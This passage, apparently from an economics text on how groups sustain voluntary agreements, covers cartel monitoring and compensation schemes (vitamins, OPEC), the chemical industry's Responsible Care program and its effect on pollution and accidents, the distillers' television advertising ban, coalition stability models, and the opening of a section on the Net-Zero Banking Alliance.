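The Institute left each refiner free to choose its own price and output, but the refiner was supposed to announce its terms openly and sell to everyone on those terms. The Institute also standardized the other terms of sale, because a refiner that could not cut its price openly could still use them to favor a customer. The refiners therefore monitored terms of sale rather than quantities. Uniform terms made discounts easier to notice, and prices rose even though the refiners had not agreed on a price.

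Refiners kept finding ways to compete that the agreement did not cover, and the others responded with new restrictions at the weekly meetings. The meetings also let a refiner explain an unusual sale before its rivals mistook it for cheating. In Green and Porter's model, members cannot explain themselves this way, and a price war results.

Refiners cheated nonetheless. The notes record only breaches that somebody noticed and raised, so they cannot show how many discounts went undetected. In the recorded cases, most refiners reacted mildly, usually by ignoring the breach or matching it. Genesove and Mullin attribute this restraint partly to the refiners' contracts with their selling agents. A refiner that can identify a breach has little need for a general price war, because matching the rival's concession removes the rival's advantage without ruining the price for everybody.

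Members of other cartels reached similar conclusions. Under their international agreement, bromine producers usually settled violations by negotiating a payment from one firm to another. American steelmakers in the 1930s responded to unexpected falls in demand by competing harder, but only briefly and not very fiercely.

### Compensation and punishment

*Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2010) examines 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. About 80 percent of them exchanged sales, production or price data to monitor their members. In the cartel for pre-insulated pipes, each firm's auditors certified its yearly sales and the members exchanged the certificates. Several European cartels sent their figures to Fides, a company in Zurich that added them up and returned the totals.

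A third of the cartels also adopted a *compensation scheme*, an advance agreement on what happens when a member sells more than its quota. In the vitamin A cartel, a producer that was ahead of its quota during the year had to slow its sales so that the others could catch up. If it was still well ahead in December, it had to buy vitamins from the producers that had fallen short. Citric acid producers had a similar rule.

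Compensation avoids much of the problem that Green and Porter described. A member that sells too much pays whether it cheated or its customers happened to order more, so nobody has to decide which it was. If it has to give back what it gained, it also has little reason to cheat, however impatient it is. But the members need sales figures they can believe, and the firm that owes compensation has to be willing to pay it.

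Levenstein and Suslow estimated how such features affected a cartel's risk of "natural death" in a given year. They define this as a cartel ending because of cheating, the growth of firms outside the cartel, or a member voluntarily reporting it to the authorities in return for leniency. Shell, for instance, reported a wax cartel in March 2005, a month after its members had met in Hamburg and failed to agree on prices. A hazard ratio of 0.5 means half the yearly risk of an otherwise identical cartel, and a ratio of 2 means twice that risk.

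| Feature of the cartel | Share of the 81 cartels | Hazard ratio for natural death |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation scheme | 33% | 0.14 |
| Trade association helped run it | 31% | 0.22 |
| Members had set shares, regions or customers | 80% | 0.59 (not statistically significant) |
| Members retaliated after cheating | 19% | 4.11 |

A cartel with a compensation scheme thus had about one-seventh of the usual risk, and one whose members retaliated had about four times the usual risk. The higher risk with retaliation does not contradict the theory that punishment holds cartels together, because the theory relies on the threat of punishment, which Levenstein and Suslow found in practically every cartel. Members actually retaliated when that threat had failed to deter cheating.

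Retaliation may also be a symptom of an underlying dispute over what the agreement should be. When the pipe producer Løgstør rejected the terms that the industry leader ABB proposed, prices in the main markets fell by 20 percent. A cartel with disputes like that would be fragile whether or not its members punished anyone, and members who trust each other enough to set up a compensation scheme might have stayed together without one.

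The figures also deserve some caution because they rest on 32 natural deaths. When Levenstein and Suslow used only the 57 cartels for which they had data on industry concentration, the ratio for retaliation fell to 2.47 and was no longer statistically significant, while the ratio for compensation stayed at 0.15. They counted a cartel as having a compensation scheme if it used one at any point in its life. Longer-lived cartels had more time to adopt one, which would make the schemes look more protective than they are. This bias cannot explain the result for retaliation, because long-lived cartels also had more time to retaliate.

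Their estimates bear on two predictions from the simple theory of repeated games. The number of members made no significant difference to a cartel's survival, although in theory larger cartels should be harder to sustain. Impatience mattered, but only in individual firms. If one member earned too little to cover its interest payments, the risk of natural death was 3.4 times as high, whereas changes in the general interest rate had no detectable effect. A firm close to bankruptcy needs cash now and may not survive long enough to be punished for cheating.

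### What ends cartels

Studies of cartels put their average life at about five years, but the distribution has two peaks. In Levenstein and Suslow's earlier sample of 42 international cartels from the 1990s, many lasted only a year, about twice as many lasted four to six years, and a few lasted more than 20. The later sample of 81 has fewer early failures. Its cartels lasted 8.1 years on average, and just under 10 percent ended within two years.

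Cheating seldom ended cartels. In the case histories of 50 separate cartels in 19 industries, the entry of new competitors ended just over a third, and failed bargaining among members ended about a quarter. Wars and legal action ended another quarter, and cheating ended three cartels. The later study includes 79 cartels for which it is known why they ended. Six ended mainly through cheating and seven through the growth of non-member firms. Most of the rest ended with an antitrust case or a member's confession. In many of them, some members had cheated for years and the others had tolerated it.

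Some older studies give cheating a bigger role. One attributes 10 of 23 breakdowns to internal conflict, and another about a quarter of 71. But these studies group secret discounts with open disagreement over market shares, and only a close reading of the cartel members' records can separate the two.

Bargaining problems also tend to trouble a cartel early, and entry later. Members can learn to bargain. Swedish brewers spent about a decade in largely unsuccessful negotiations before they formed a cartel with better controls in 1894, and the one they formed in 1906 lasted fifty years. But the longer a cartel lasts, the more time outsiders have to respond to its high price.

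When demand or costs change, the old quotas no longer suit every member, and the cartel has to renegotiate them. Uncertain demand shortened the lives of cartels between the world wars more than industry structure did. Levenstein and Suslow found no clear effect of recessions or exchange rates on the modern cartels, perhaps because those years had no shock comparable to the Great Depression.

### The cartels nobody recorded

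All 81 cartels in the later study came from convictions. The sample probably misses many very short cartels, so Levenstein and Suslow warn that it may overstate how long cartels last on average. Stigler worried about the opposite bias, that the literature was full of conspiracies wrecked by secret discounts because the ones that controlled discounting were less likely to be reported or detected.

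Researchers have partial remedies. Levenstein and Suslow separate cartels that ended on their own from those that the authorities ended. In their estimates, a cartel that prosecutors stopped in its ninth year counts as having lasted nine years without ending on its own. This properly accounts for cartels that were cut short, but not for those that never entered the sample. They also compare convicted cartels with legal ones, which had less to hide, and find a similar mix of short-lived and long-lived cartels. Harrington and Wei's correction addresses how long cartels last but doesn't explain why they end.

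The absence of failed cartels from the record matters most for the finding that cheating is a minor problem. If firms cannot detect each other's discounts, their agreement may collapse within weeks or they may never attempt one, and neither outcome leaves a record. The aluminum phosphide cartel, which lasted eleven months before one producer undercut the target price by a wide margin, is probably a rare recorded example of a common event. The evidence therefore supports only the narrower claim that cheating rarely destroys a cartel whose members have already found a way to monitor each other.

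### Vitamins

The vitamin cartels of the 1990s come close to a controlled comparison, because several of the same companies ran separate agreements for different vitamins. The main organizers were Hoffmann-La Roche of Switzerland and BASF of Germany. Monitoring was sometimes easy. Takeda was the only member of the vitamin B2 cartel that produced in Japan, so Roche could check Takeda's foreign sales using the Japanese government's export statistics.

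Chinese exports were the main reason the agreements on vitamins B1, B2 and B6 ended. Chinese producers' share of the world market for vitamin B6 rose from 3 percent in 1991 to 48 percent in 1993. By the first half of 1994 the members recognized that their agreement could not continue. Members had also cheated, particularly in B2, but better monitoring of them could not have stopped producers who had never joined.

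Igami and Sugaya, in *Measuring the Incentive to Collude* (2022), used evidence from American courts and European authorities to estimate whether a member of these cartels could expect to earn more by continuing to collude or by cheating and then facing competition. This is the comparison in the discount factor formula, made with real costs and demand. For vitamin C, the incentive to continue was probably negative by 1995, when that cartel collapsed. For vitamins A and E and beta carotene, it was clearly positive until prosecutors ended those cartels in 1999.

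In simulations, some mergers among the vitamin C producers prolonged the cartel, as one would expect if fewer members make collusion easier. Others made it less stable by increasing the differences in the members' costs.

### OPEC

The best-known output agreement is OPEC's, among oil-exporting states. Levenstein and Suslow leave it out of their studies because governments want more than profit, including economic stability at home and influence abroad, and enforce agreements differently. But OPEC faces the same difficulties as private cartels. Its members have a reason to understate their production, so it judges compliance partly from estimates by outside agencies and consultancies.

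For much of the early 1980s Saudi Arabia offset other OPEC members' overproduction by cutting its own output, so its exports shrank while theirs did not. In late 1985 it abandoned this policy and greatly increased production, and within months the price of oil had fallen by more than half. Since 2016 OPEC has coordinated its output with Russia and several other producers in a larger group known as OPEC+. Angola left OPEC at the end of 2023 after rejecting its quota.

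OPEC+ also has a compensation scheme, under which countries that exceed their quotas are supposed to produce less than their quotas later. Iraq and Kazakhstan both submitted schedules for such cuts in 2024, but Kazakhstan was again producing well above its quota in 2025, as a large expansion of its Tengiz field came into operation. The scheme gives the other members only a promise of future cuts, whereas a firm in the vitamin A cartel that had sold too much had to pay its rivals by buying their product at the end of the year.

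## Joining without complying: the chemical industry's Responsible Care program

The chemical companies in Responsible Care promised to keep improving, a vaguer commitment than a cartel's quota, which every member understands. For more than a decade, the program required no independent checks.

### From Bhopal to a code

On December 3, 1984, methyl isocyanate leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. It remains the deadliest industrial accident on record. The accident soon hurt other chemical firms too. According to trade reports that Barnett and King quote, insurers became reluctant to cover anything connected with chemicals, including operations that posed no danger to the public. A vice president of Dow Chemical later recalled learning that a company could have the best safety performance in the world and still suffer from another company's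 accident.

In polls, the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. King and Lenox report that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another.

Barnett and King compare an industry's shared reputation to a common pasture. A herder who adds a cow keeps all the profit, but every herder shares the damage to the grass. Similarly, one firm's carelessness harms the whole industry's reputation. Governments sometimes worsen the problem by treating all firms alike. US officials could not tell which companies had filled the country's toxic waste dumps, so they charged every chemical producer a fee toward the cleanup.

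Large firms have the strongest reason to protect a shared reputation. Suppose a better reputation is worth 100 to the industry. A firm with a fifth of the business gains 20 and would spend up to that amount even if no other firm did anything, while a firm with a hundredth of the business gains only 1. King and Lenox suggest that companies like Du Pont stood to gain enough to have good reason to support a program even if smaller firms took advantage of it.

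The Chemical Manufacturers Association, which became the American Chemistry Council in 2000, approved the program in September 1988. Its *1990-1991 Directory* dates the members' vote to make participation compulsory to October 1988, a year earlier than King and Lenox do. The program had ten guiding principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices. The codes covered relations with neighbors and emergency planning, pollution, process safety, employees' health, distribution, and the care of products after sale.

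Members had to make "good-faith efforts" to put the codes into practice, but they set their own targets. Each firm assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the program, but it had never done so. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". According to Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice*, only a consultant knew at first how any particular firm was doing.

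### Adverse selection and shirking

*Adverse selection* occurs when a voluntary program attracts the worst performers because they gain most from its good name. Suppose membership costs 3 a year in dues and paperwork. A clean firm already faces few lawsuits and protests, so the program's good name saves it only 2, while a dirty firm saves 8. If the program cannot keep the dirty firm out, only the dirty firm joins. As the public learns what kind of firm belongs, the good name loses its value, and any clean firms still in the program have less reason to stay.

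*Shirking*, which economists call moral hazard, happens after a firm has joined. If nobody can see whether a member follows the codes, it gets the same credit either way. Membership can even make its conduct worse. Suppose a firm outside the program can spend 5 to cut its emissions and avoid protests and lawsuits that would cost it 6, so it makes the cuts. Once it joins, the program's good name reduces the cost of those protests and lawsuits to 2, and spending 5 to avoid them no longer makes sense.

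King and Lenox describe this protection as partly a smoke screen and partly insurance. When every company follows the same code, critics find it harder to pick out the bad ones, and a company facing a lawsuit can argue that it followed accepted practice.

Adverse selection and shirking can each make a program meaningless without any member leaving, and membership may even grow, as Responsible Care's did. The two look different in the data because adverse selection brings in firms that already pollute heavily, while shirking shows up in what firms do after joining.

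### What members' emissions showed

King and Lenox looked for both in the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database to which American plants have had to report their releases of listed chemicals since 1987. Their data run to 1996 and cover 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. Fewer than a tenth of the firms were members, but they owned about a third of the plants.

Comparing pounds of emissions would have been misleading, because chemicals differ in toxicity and plants differ in size. King and Lenox therefore weighted 246 chemicals by the amount that a plant may spill before it must take emergency action. The limit is one pound for highly toxic substances such as arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. For each year and each narrow sector of the industry, they then estimated how much a plant of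 a given size would normally emit. A plant's *relative emissions* are

actual emissions − emissions predicted from its size, sector and year,

expressed in standard deviations. A positive figure means that the plant is dirtier than its peers. A firm's score is the average for its plants, weighted by size.

In 1990, firms were more likely to belong to Responsible Care if they were larger, concentrated on chemicals, or had names or brands that business students recognized. These firms had the most reputation to protect. But firms in dirtier sectors were also more likely to belong, as were firms that polluted more than others in their own sector.

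King and Lenox interpret the last finding as adverse selection. The 1990 figures are weak evidence for that, because many of those members had joined the trade association before the program existed. The firms that joined between 1991 and 1996 are a better test. They were also dirtier than non-members, though by a smaller margin. The firms that left were dirtier than non-members too, so the mix of members hardly changed. Clean firms did not leave to avoid being associated with dirty ones, and the program did not collapse.

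King and Lenox's main result is that from 1990 to 1996, members' relative emissions improved more slowly than those of similar non-members, by about 0.045 standard deviations a year. When they instead compared each firm with itself before and after it joined or left, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Few firms had changed status, which made this estimate imprecise. King and Lenox warn against concluding firmly that membership slowed improvement, but they are more confident that membership did not speed it up.

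The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half in these years. After 1990, non-members' annual rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by only about 2. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have helped by drawing critics' attention to the firms outside it. The difference may also have arisen because members reported their emissions more carefully at the start or had already made the easy cuts.

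### Correcting for who joined

Firms choose whether to join Responsible Care, so a simple comparison of members with non-members is unreliable. If the program attracts firms that find pollution hard to reduce, members will improve slowly even if the program helps them. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to remove this effect using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001.

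Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's method requires an *instrumental variable*, something that makes a firm more likely to join the program but has no other effect on pollution at the plant being studied. An earlier draft of *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* gives the example of regulators pressing Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Since Dow must make improvements there anyway, joining costs the company less, and its Louisiana plant becomes more likely to belong. Yet the pressure in New Jersey gives Dow no direct reason to change anything in Louisiana. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger therefore used the characteristics of a firm's other plants as instrumental variables. For the full sample, which included firms with a single plant, they used whether the firm had belonged to the association before the program began and how common membership was in its part of the industry.

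By one estimate, membership in Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with an equivalent plant outside the program. Pollution across all the plants studied was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase would cancel three to four years of that decline.

The estimate is valid only if a firm's plants have nothing else in common that affects their pollution. If a careless head office runs dirty plants everywhere, the condition of its New Jersey plant helps predict the condition of its Louisiana plant. Statistical tests in the earlier draft found no sign of this problem, but such tests cannot rule it out.

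The size of the effect also changed between versions. The draft used 2,735 plants and measured air pollution per employee. It found no significant average effect, with likely values ranging from a 2 percent reduction to a 12 percent increase. The evidence that members polluted more because of the program is therefore weaker than the published figure suggests. But even the draft suggests that the program achieved little of the reduction that the pollution code promised. It found that the program had significantly reduced pollution per employee at only about 1 percent of participating plants.

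### Protecting a reputation

The program succeeded by another measure. Barnett and King studied 92 accidents that injured or killed someone at chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000, leaving out Bhopal because it was so extreme. For each one, they measured how far the share prices of other firms with chemical operations departed from their expected values over the next five days. The other firms' losses grew after Bhopal and shrank after Responsible Care began.

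The timing alone is weak evidence, because by the 1990s memories of Bhopal were fading and people could look up what a plant released. But Barnett and King also found signs that accidents at members' plants in particular did less harm to the rest of the industry. If people had simply lost interest in chemical accidents, the effect of non-members' accidents should have weakened just as much.

A program can limit the backlash after an accident without making any plant cleaner. An accident frightens people most when they take it as evidence of dangers they had not known about. A train crash may kill many people and cause little alarm about railways, while a minor leak at a nuclear waste site can cause a great deal, because few people understand how the site works. The first part of Responsible Care addressed this lack of understanding. Companies gave thousands of plant tours and explained their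 risks to local officials, and the association spent millions of dollars on advertising. A company that already had contacts in the town could also reassure people faster after an accident. An association can also lobby against new regulation, whether or not its members have improved.

Barnett and King contrast this with a program that works as a *signal*, showing the public which firms are better. A signal must be too expensive for bad firms to acquire, and it normally needs an independent auditor. Responsible Care had neither in the 1990s. It could calm fears about the industry, but it gave people no reliable way to tell good members from bad.

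Nash describes 1995 interviews at 16 mid-sized members that fit this account. Some managers said the program had changed little beyond their paperwork, while others called it a whole new way of thinking. Nearly all the firms had involved employees more in community relations, and all had started to check the safety practices of the companies that transported their chemicals. These changes were real, but they would not show up in a plant's own emissions.

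The best evidence that the program did change conduct comes from accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years as their pollution study. Using regulatory pressure over pollution as the instrumental variable, they estimate that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a 69 percent reduction. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Preventing even that many would save an estimated $180 million a year.

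One possible reason the program reduced accidents but not pollution is that a firm loses money from its own accidents immediately. Barnett and King found that an average accident in their sample reduced the responsible firm's share price by about 1.4 percent, and a death reduced it by a further 2.6 percent. Accidents also make the news, and they had started the industry's troubles. Members therefore had their own reasons to follow good advice about preventing accidents, whereas cutting emissions cost money and few people would notice. If this is right, the codes worked as shared technical advice and did much less where following them was against a firm's interest.

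### Adding auditors

The association began to press its members harder in the mid-1990s. In 1996 it set a deadline of the end of 1999 for putting all the practices in place, and it began reporting firms that were behind to a committee of its board. Some of those firms reportedly resigned. In 2000 it decided to rank its 191 members on parts of their performance and share the ranking with all of them. It also offered reviews by a team of industry managers and people from the community, and by July 2000 about half the members had accepted one.

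The larger change came in 2002, when the association announced that independent auditors would have to certify every member. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, describe two reasons. Critics had stopped trusting self-assessment, and regulations had grown to cover 75 percent of the program's activities, up from 13 percent in 1988. The program therefore required less beyond what the law did, although none of its rules had been loosened. Certification began in 2005. Members had to complete their first audits by the end of 2007 and renew their certificates every three years.

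Andrew King, whose study with Lenox had helped prompt the reforms, was hopeful at first. In an article for the Tuck School of Business, he wrote that the association had also designed a system to discipline firms that failed to comply. He cited new research in which members were more likely than before to have environmental management systems that reduced the toxic chemicals they generated.

Later evidence is less encouraging. The published version of the certification study, by Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), covers 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. It compares the change in members' emissions after 2005 with the change at other chemical plants over the same years, to exclude the effects of anything that influenced the whole industry. Certification had no statistically discernible effect on emissions. In the 2013 draft, members' plants emitted more than others throughout, and emissions from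 both groups fell, but certification did not change the rate. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, by Li, Khanna and Vidovic, covers 1,136 plants over the same period and finds no significant effect on accidents either.

These results do not rule out an effect. Serious accidents are rare, so a moderate improvement would be hard to detect, and the data end only three years after the deadline for the first audits. But there is reason to expect little from this kind of certification. The auditors checked that a company had a system for setting environmental goals and measuring its progress toward them. They did not require any particular level of emissions, so a company could set itself easy goals and still pass every audit.

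Audits have had better results elsewhere. The association modeled its certificate on ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. Vidovic and colleagues report that the two most systematic studies of ISO 14001 found larger pollution cuts at certified plants than at uncertified ones. Part of the difference may be that plants generally choose to seek ISO 14001, while Responsible Care imposed certification on every member, including those that had joined for cover.

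### A program that expelled members

The National Association of Chemical Distributors, whose members buy and resell chemicals, started its own program in 1991 and enforced it more strictly. Nash recounts that it suspended several companies for missing the first self-assessment deadline in 1992. In 1995 it expelled three companies for refusing to take part in an outside review of their written policies. In 1998 it voted to require on-site audits, and nine more companies lost their membership for refusing them.

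The distributors could be strict because their suppliers cared about the result. Responsible Care required manufacturers to check how distributors handled their chemicals, and each manufacturer did this in its own way, so a distributor with many suppliers faced many different audits. A single audit that every supplier would accept saved the distributor trouble, and a distributor that refused it risked losing suppliers.

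A manufacturer that quit its own association had much less to lose. It could still benefit from the association's lobbying and advertising without paying dues. Expelling a member would also have cost the association dues it relied on, and antitrust law limited the penalties competitors could impose on one another. Yet the same manufacturers were willing to impose strict conditions on their distributors, because they could enforce those conditions by buying and selling elsewhere.

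The distributors' record is incomplete evidence that expulsion works. In the cases Nash describes, the association expelled companies for refusing to be checked, not for running dangerous warehouses, and it kept their names secret. Expelling companies that refuse checks should discourage firms with something to hide from joining or staying, which addresses adverse selection. Nash had no data on whether the remaining members caused less pollution or fewer accidents, and called for research comparing them with similar firms outside the association.

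### The nuclear industry's inspectors

American nuclear utilities formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. Their reputations depended on one another even more than those of chemical firms did. Investors sold shares in electric utilities generally after the accident, and the institute's founding chairman concluded that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee". Joseph Rees's history of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), takes its title from this idea.

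The institute sends experienced people from the industry to review how each plant operates. Insurers and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, backed these reviews, so a utility that ignored them risked more than its peers' disapproval. King and Lenox, drawing on Rees, report that the institute twice gave the commission its own assessment of a plant. The commission then did its own inspection, and in one case it ordered a shutdown. Rees called the commission the "regulatory gorilla in the closet" and judged the institute highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents.

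King and Lenox infer that a program may need penalties from outsiders who are well informed about its members. The comparison is consistent with this but cannot establish it, because the nuclear industry also had fewer companies, and government regulation limited competition between them. A utility that spent more on safety therefore had less reason to fear losing customers to a cheaper rival. Any of these differences could explain why the institute did better.

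It is also hard to know how much the institute contributed to the improvement in nuclear safety. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that in concentrated industries nearly every firm tends to join such a program at about the same time. That leaves no group of non-members for comparison. Responsible Care is easier to study because most chemical firms stayed out.

Responsible Care's 2005 change avoids some of these difficulties because it added auditors while the industry and codes stayed much the same. Its disappointing results suggest that inspection accomplishes little when members choose their own targets and face no serious penalty for missing them. The results do not show what would have happened if the association had also limited emissions and expelled firms that exceeded the limits. Even expulsion would have been a mild penalty by the nuclear industry's standards, because an expelled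 firm could have kept selling chemicals, whereas a reactor earns nothing while it is shut.

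## Open exit and unequal burdens: liquor advertising and climate alliances

Secret cheating was never much of a danger to the American distillers' pact against broadcast advertising, because television advertisements are public. A chemical firm, by contrast, could neglect Responsible Care's codes for years without the public noticing. The distillers' pact lasted about half a century, then collapsed within eight months once one large member began to break it openly.

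### The distillers' ban

American distillers agreed in 1936, three years after the repeal of Prohibition, not to advertise on radio, and extended the ban to television in 1948. Thomas Hemphill, writing in the magazine Regulation (1998), describes the radio ban as a concession to people angered by repeal. Brewers and winemakers aroused less hostility and saw no need for a similar rule. From the start, therefore, the ban left out competitors who sold to many of the same drinkers.

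The ban probably cost the distillers little at first. Companies often advertise simply to persuade people to switch brands, as the federal trade commissioner Roscoe Starek pointed out in a speech after the ban ended. If commercials mostly move sales from one distiller to another, they can all save money by staying off the air together. Each distiller also knew that its rivals would see any breach at once and could respond with their own commercials.

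This reasoning works only while a distiller's main rivals are other distillers. From 1970 to 1995, spirits fell from 44 to 29 percent of the American alcohol market, while beer rose from 45 to 59 percent. Annual sales of spirits peaked at about 200 million cases in 1979 and had dropped to 135 million by 1996. The ban may have had little to do with the decline, which the analysts cited by Hemphill blamed on healthier lifestyles, stricter attitudes to drunk driving and a general move away from strong drink. But distillers could see brewers spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year on television, and many concluded that their own restraint was putting them at a disadvantage.

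Seagram, the maker of Crown Royal and Chivas Regal whiskies, planned its exit in a 27-page memorandum in the fall of 1995. Its executives decided to start with cable channels and local stations and see what happened, without a public announcement or a big national campaign.

Seagram's first commercial ran in March 1996, during a little-watched equestrian event on cable. In June a station in Corpus Christi, Texas, showed it too, and Seagram then advertised in the Boston and Houston areas. Domecq Importers had broken the ban before Seagram did. The Los Angeles Times noted in *Seagram Plans More TV Ads for Whiskey* that Domecq had advertised a brandy on Spanish-language television over the years without causing much controversy. The pact had survived that breach in a small part of the market, but Seagram was a major producer and its rivals already had doubts about the ban.

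None of the big distillers seems to have tried to punish Seagram. One competitor prepared its own commercials, and the makers of Jack Daniel's said they were inclined to end the ban. On November 7, 1996, the policy board of the distillers' trade association voted unanimously to repeal it. The board's eight members represented about 90 percent of the spirits sold in the United States.

The unanimous vote suggests that this was no longer a prisoner's dilemma. By 1996 most distillers apparently expected to earn more without the ban than with it. Members of such a pact cannot punish a defector, because the worst they can do is abandon the pact themselves, which they would all prefer anyway. Some board members may have voted for repeal only because Seagram had already left, but public statements before the vote suggest that distillers really did want to compete with beer.

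The threat of regulation had also weakened. A bill to write the ban into law stalled in Congress, and a Supreme Court ruling in May 1996 made such a law harder to defend. Some analysts thought distillers would gain even from new advertising restrictions if they covered all alcohol, because brewers advertised far more and would lose more.

### The broadcasters keep the ban going

After the repeal, the distillers got much less airtime than they wanted. ABC, CBS and Fox announced that they would refuse liquor commercials, while NBC left the choice to its stations and advised them to refuse. Most large cable channels refused too. The broadcasters had become *gatekeepers*, parties outside a pact who make defection less profitable by refusing to deal with defectors.

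The networks had good commercial reasons to refuse liquor advertising. Brewers spent $626 million on television advertising in 1995, while distillers spent $227.6 million on advertising of every kind, according to trade association figures in the Los Angeles Times' *Clinton Jawbones Liquor Manufacturers*. Even if the distillers had moved their whole budget to television, they would have spent little more than a third as much there as the brewers. A public outcry over whiskey commercials might also have led the government to restrict beer commercials, and the networks did not want to risk that revenue for the smaller amount they could earn from liquor.

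Robert Johnson, whose cable network accepted liquor advertising, suggested that the networks also did not want to anger the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, who opposed liquor advertising, while the commission was deciding whether to charge broadcasters for new digital channels. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the commission gave the channels away in April 1997 and the networks kept refusing the ads. A year later, Seagram had advertised in 51 television markets, but mostly on independent stations in smaller cities, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Seagram to Continue TV-Radio Advertising*.

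In December 2001 NBC broke with the other networks and agreed to run commercials for Diageo, the British owner of Smirnoff vodka. The commercials would air only after 9 p.m. or during late-night programs, and for the first four months they would carry only warnings against alcohol abuse under the brand's name. NBC showed the first one during *Saturday Night Live*.

The commerce committees of both houses of Congress then asked NBC to reconsider or explain itself at hearings. NBC gave up the plan on March 20, 2002, before showing a single ordinary liquor commercial, according to *NBC ditches plan to run liquor commercials* (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 2002). The distillers' own ban had ended more than five years earlier, and more than 2,000 radio stations and cable programs had carried their advertisements, but the broadcasters' refusal still kept them off network television.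 Congress had to pressure only one company to restore that refusal, and it did so without passing a law.

### When leaving pays

The distillers' pact had outsiders because brewers never joined. Members can also become outsiders, because a firm may do better by leaving while the others continue to hold back. *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983) gave the standard test for whether this will happen. A coalition is stable if it is both *internally stable*, meaning no member would gain by leaving, and *externally stable*, meaning no outsider would gain by joining.

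In their model, a cartel restricts output to raise the price, and outsiders produce as much as they profitably can at that price. All firms have the same costs, so an outsider always earns more than a member. They quote Stigler's older remark that the promoter of a merger can expect from each firm "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation."

A member deciding whether to leave should compare what it earns as one of k members with what it would earn outside a cartel of k − 1. The higher profit that outsiders currently earn is not enough to decide the question, because the member's departure would raise output and lower the price for everyone, including itself.

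Suppose there are ten firms, each earning 100 if there is no cartel. With the demand and cost functions in d'Aspremont and colleagues' example, a cartel of k firms gives

- each member 100 × 400/(400 − k²),
- each outsider 100 × (400/(400 − k²))².

| Members in the cartel | A member earns | It would earn by leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 133.3 | 157.2 |
| 8 | 119.0 | 129.9 |
| 6 | 109.9 | 113.8 |
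| 4 | 104.2 | 104.7 |
| 3 | 102.3 | 102.0 |

The full cartel would raise every firm's profit by a third, but any one firm could earn 157 by leaving. A member gains by leaving any cartel of four or more firms, but not a cartel of three. With three members, the seven outsiders earn 104.7 each, and any one of them would earn only 104.2 by joining. The only stable cartel therefore has three firms, and it raises the price by about 2 percent, compared with 33 percent for the full cartel.

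D'Aspremont and colleagues proved that a stable cartel always exists when the number of firms is finite. In their example, the stable cartel has three members whether the industry has four firms or four hundred. They left open whether stable cartels in large industries always include such a small share of the firms.

The members could threaten to dissolve the pact if anyone left. A leaver would then fall back to 100, so all ten would stay. But if one left anyway, the other nine would still earn 125 each by keeping the pact, so they would have little reason to carry out the threat. In the two-party examples, by contrast, no pact remains once one side leaves.

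Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, reached a similar result for countries that share a natural resource. He used two models, one of them a repeated game that allowed only punishments the countries would not later renegotiate. In both models, an agreement could do little good if many countries shared the resource. *Self-Enforcing Environmental Agreements and International Trade* reports that a stable agreement in the basic version of such models has no more than three signatories, although trade between the countries can make it considerably larger.

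Real treaties often have far more than three signatories, partly because many require so little. Finus (2008), in *Game Theoretic Research on the Design of International Environmental Agreements*, gives the example of the 1992 climate convention, which almost every country signed and which contained no specific obligation to cut emissions. Five years later, only 38 states accepted emission ceilings under the Kyoto Protocol. Finus also warns that these models assume members comply once they have joined, so they cover free riding by staying out but not by breaking the terms after joining.

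### How outsiders pull members out

In the cartel example, leaving becomes less attractive as the cartel shrinks, so firms eventually stop leaving. But a pact can lose all its members if outsiders take business from them. Suppose a pact earns each of its four member firms goodwill with the public, which they value at 2, 5, 8 and 11 a year respectively. Each outsider takes business worth 3 a year from every member, which a member can win back by leaving.

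With no outsiders, all four firms stay in the pact. When one outsider appears, staying costs 3, so the firm that values goodwill at 2 leaves and becomes a second outsider. This raises the cost to 6, and the next firm leaves. The cost rises to 9, the third firm leaves, and the cost reaches 12. The last firm then leaves too, although it was getting 11 from the pact at a cost of 3 when there was only one outsider.

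An outsider that grows puts the same pressure on an agreement as an additional outsider would. Brewers strained the ban by selling more and more beer, without having to recruit any distillers.

Firms that foresee such a chain may decide not to start it. In *Stable cartels revisited*, Diamantoudi (2005) objected that the firms in d'Aspremont and colleagues' model look only one step ahead, and proposed a test in which they foresee the further exits their own would cause. In the ten-firm example, such foresight can keep the full cartel together. If one firm left, two others would gain by following. The first would then earn about 130 outside a cartel of seven, less than the 133 it had given up. But the margin is narrow, and every firm has to predict correctly where the exits will stop.

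### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance was a large group founded in April 2021 under the United Nations Environment Programme. On paper, its members promised to cut the greenhouse gas emissions they financed to net zero by 2050. They also had to set five-year targets and report in detail on how they would meet them, according to Mongabay's *Banking alliance aimed at limiting fossil fuel investments collapses* (2025). If every member had complied fully, a bank outside the alliance could have taken on the oil and gas clients that members turned away.

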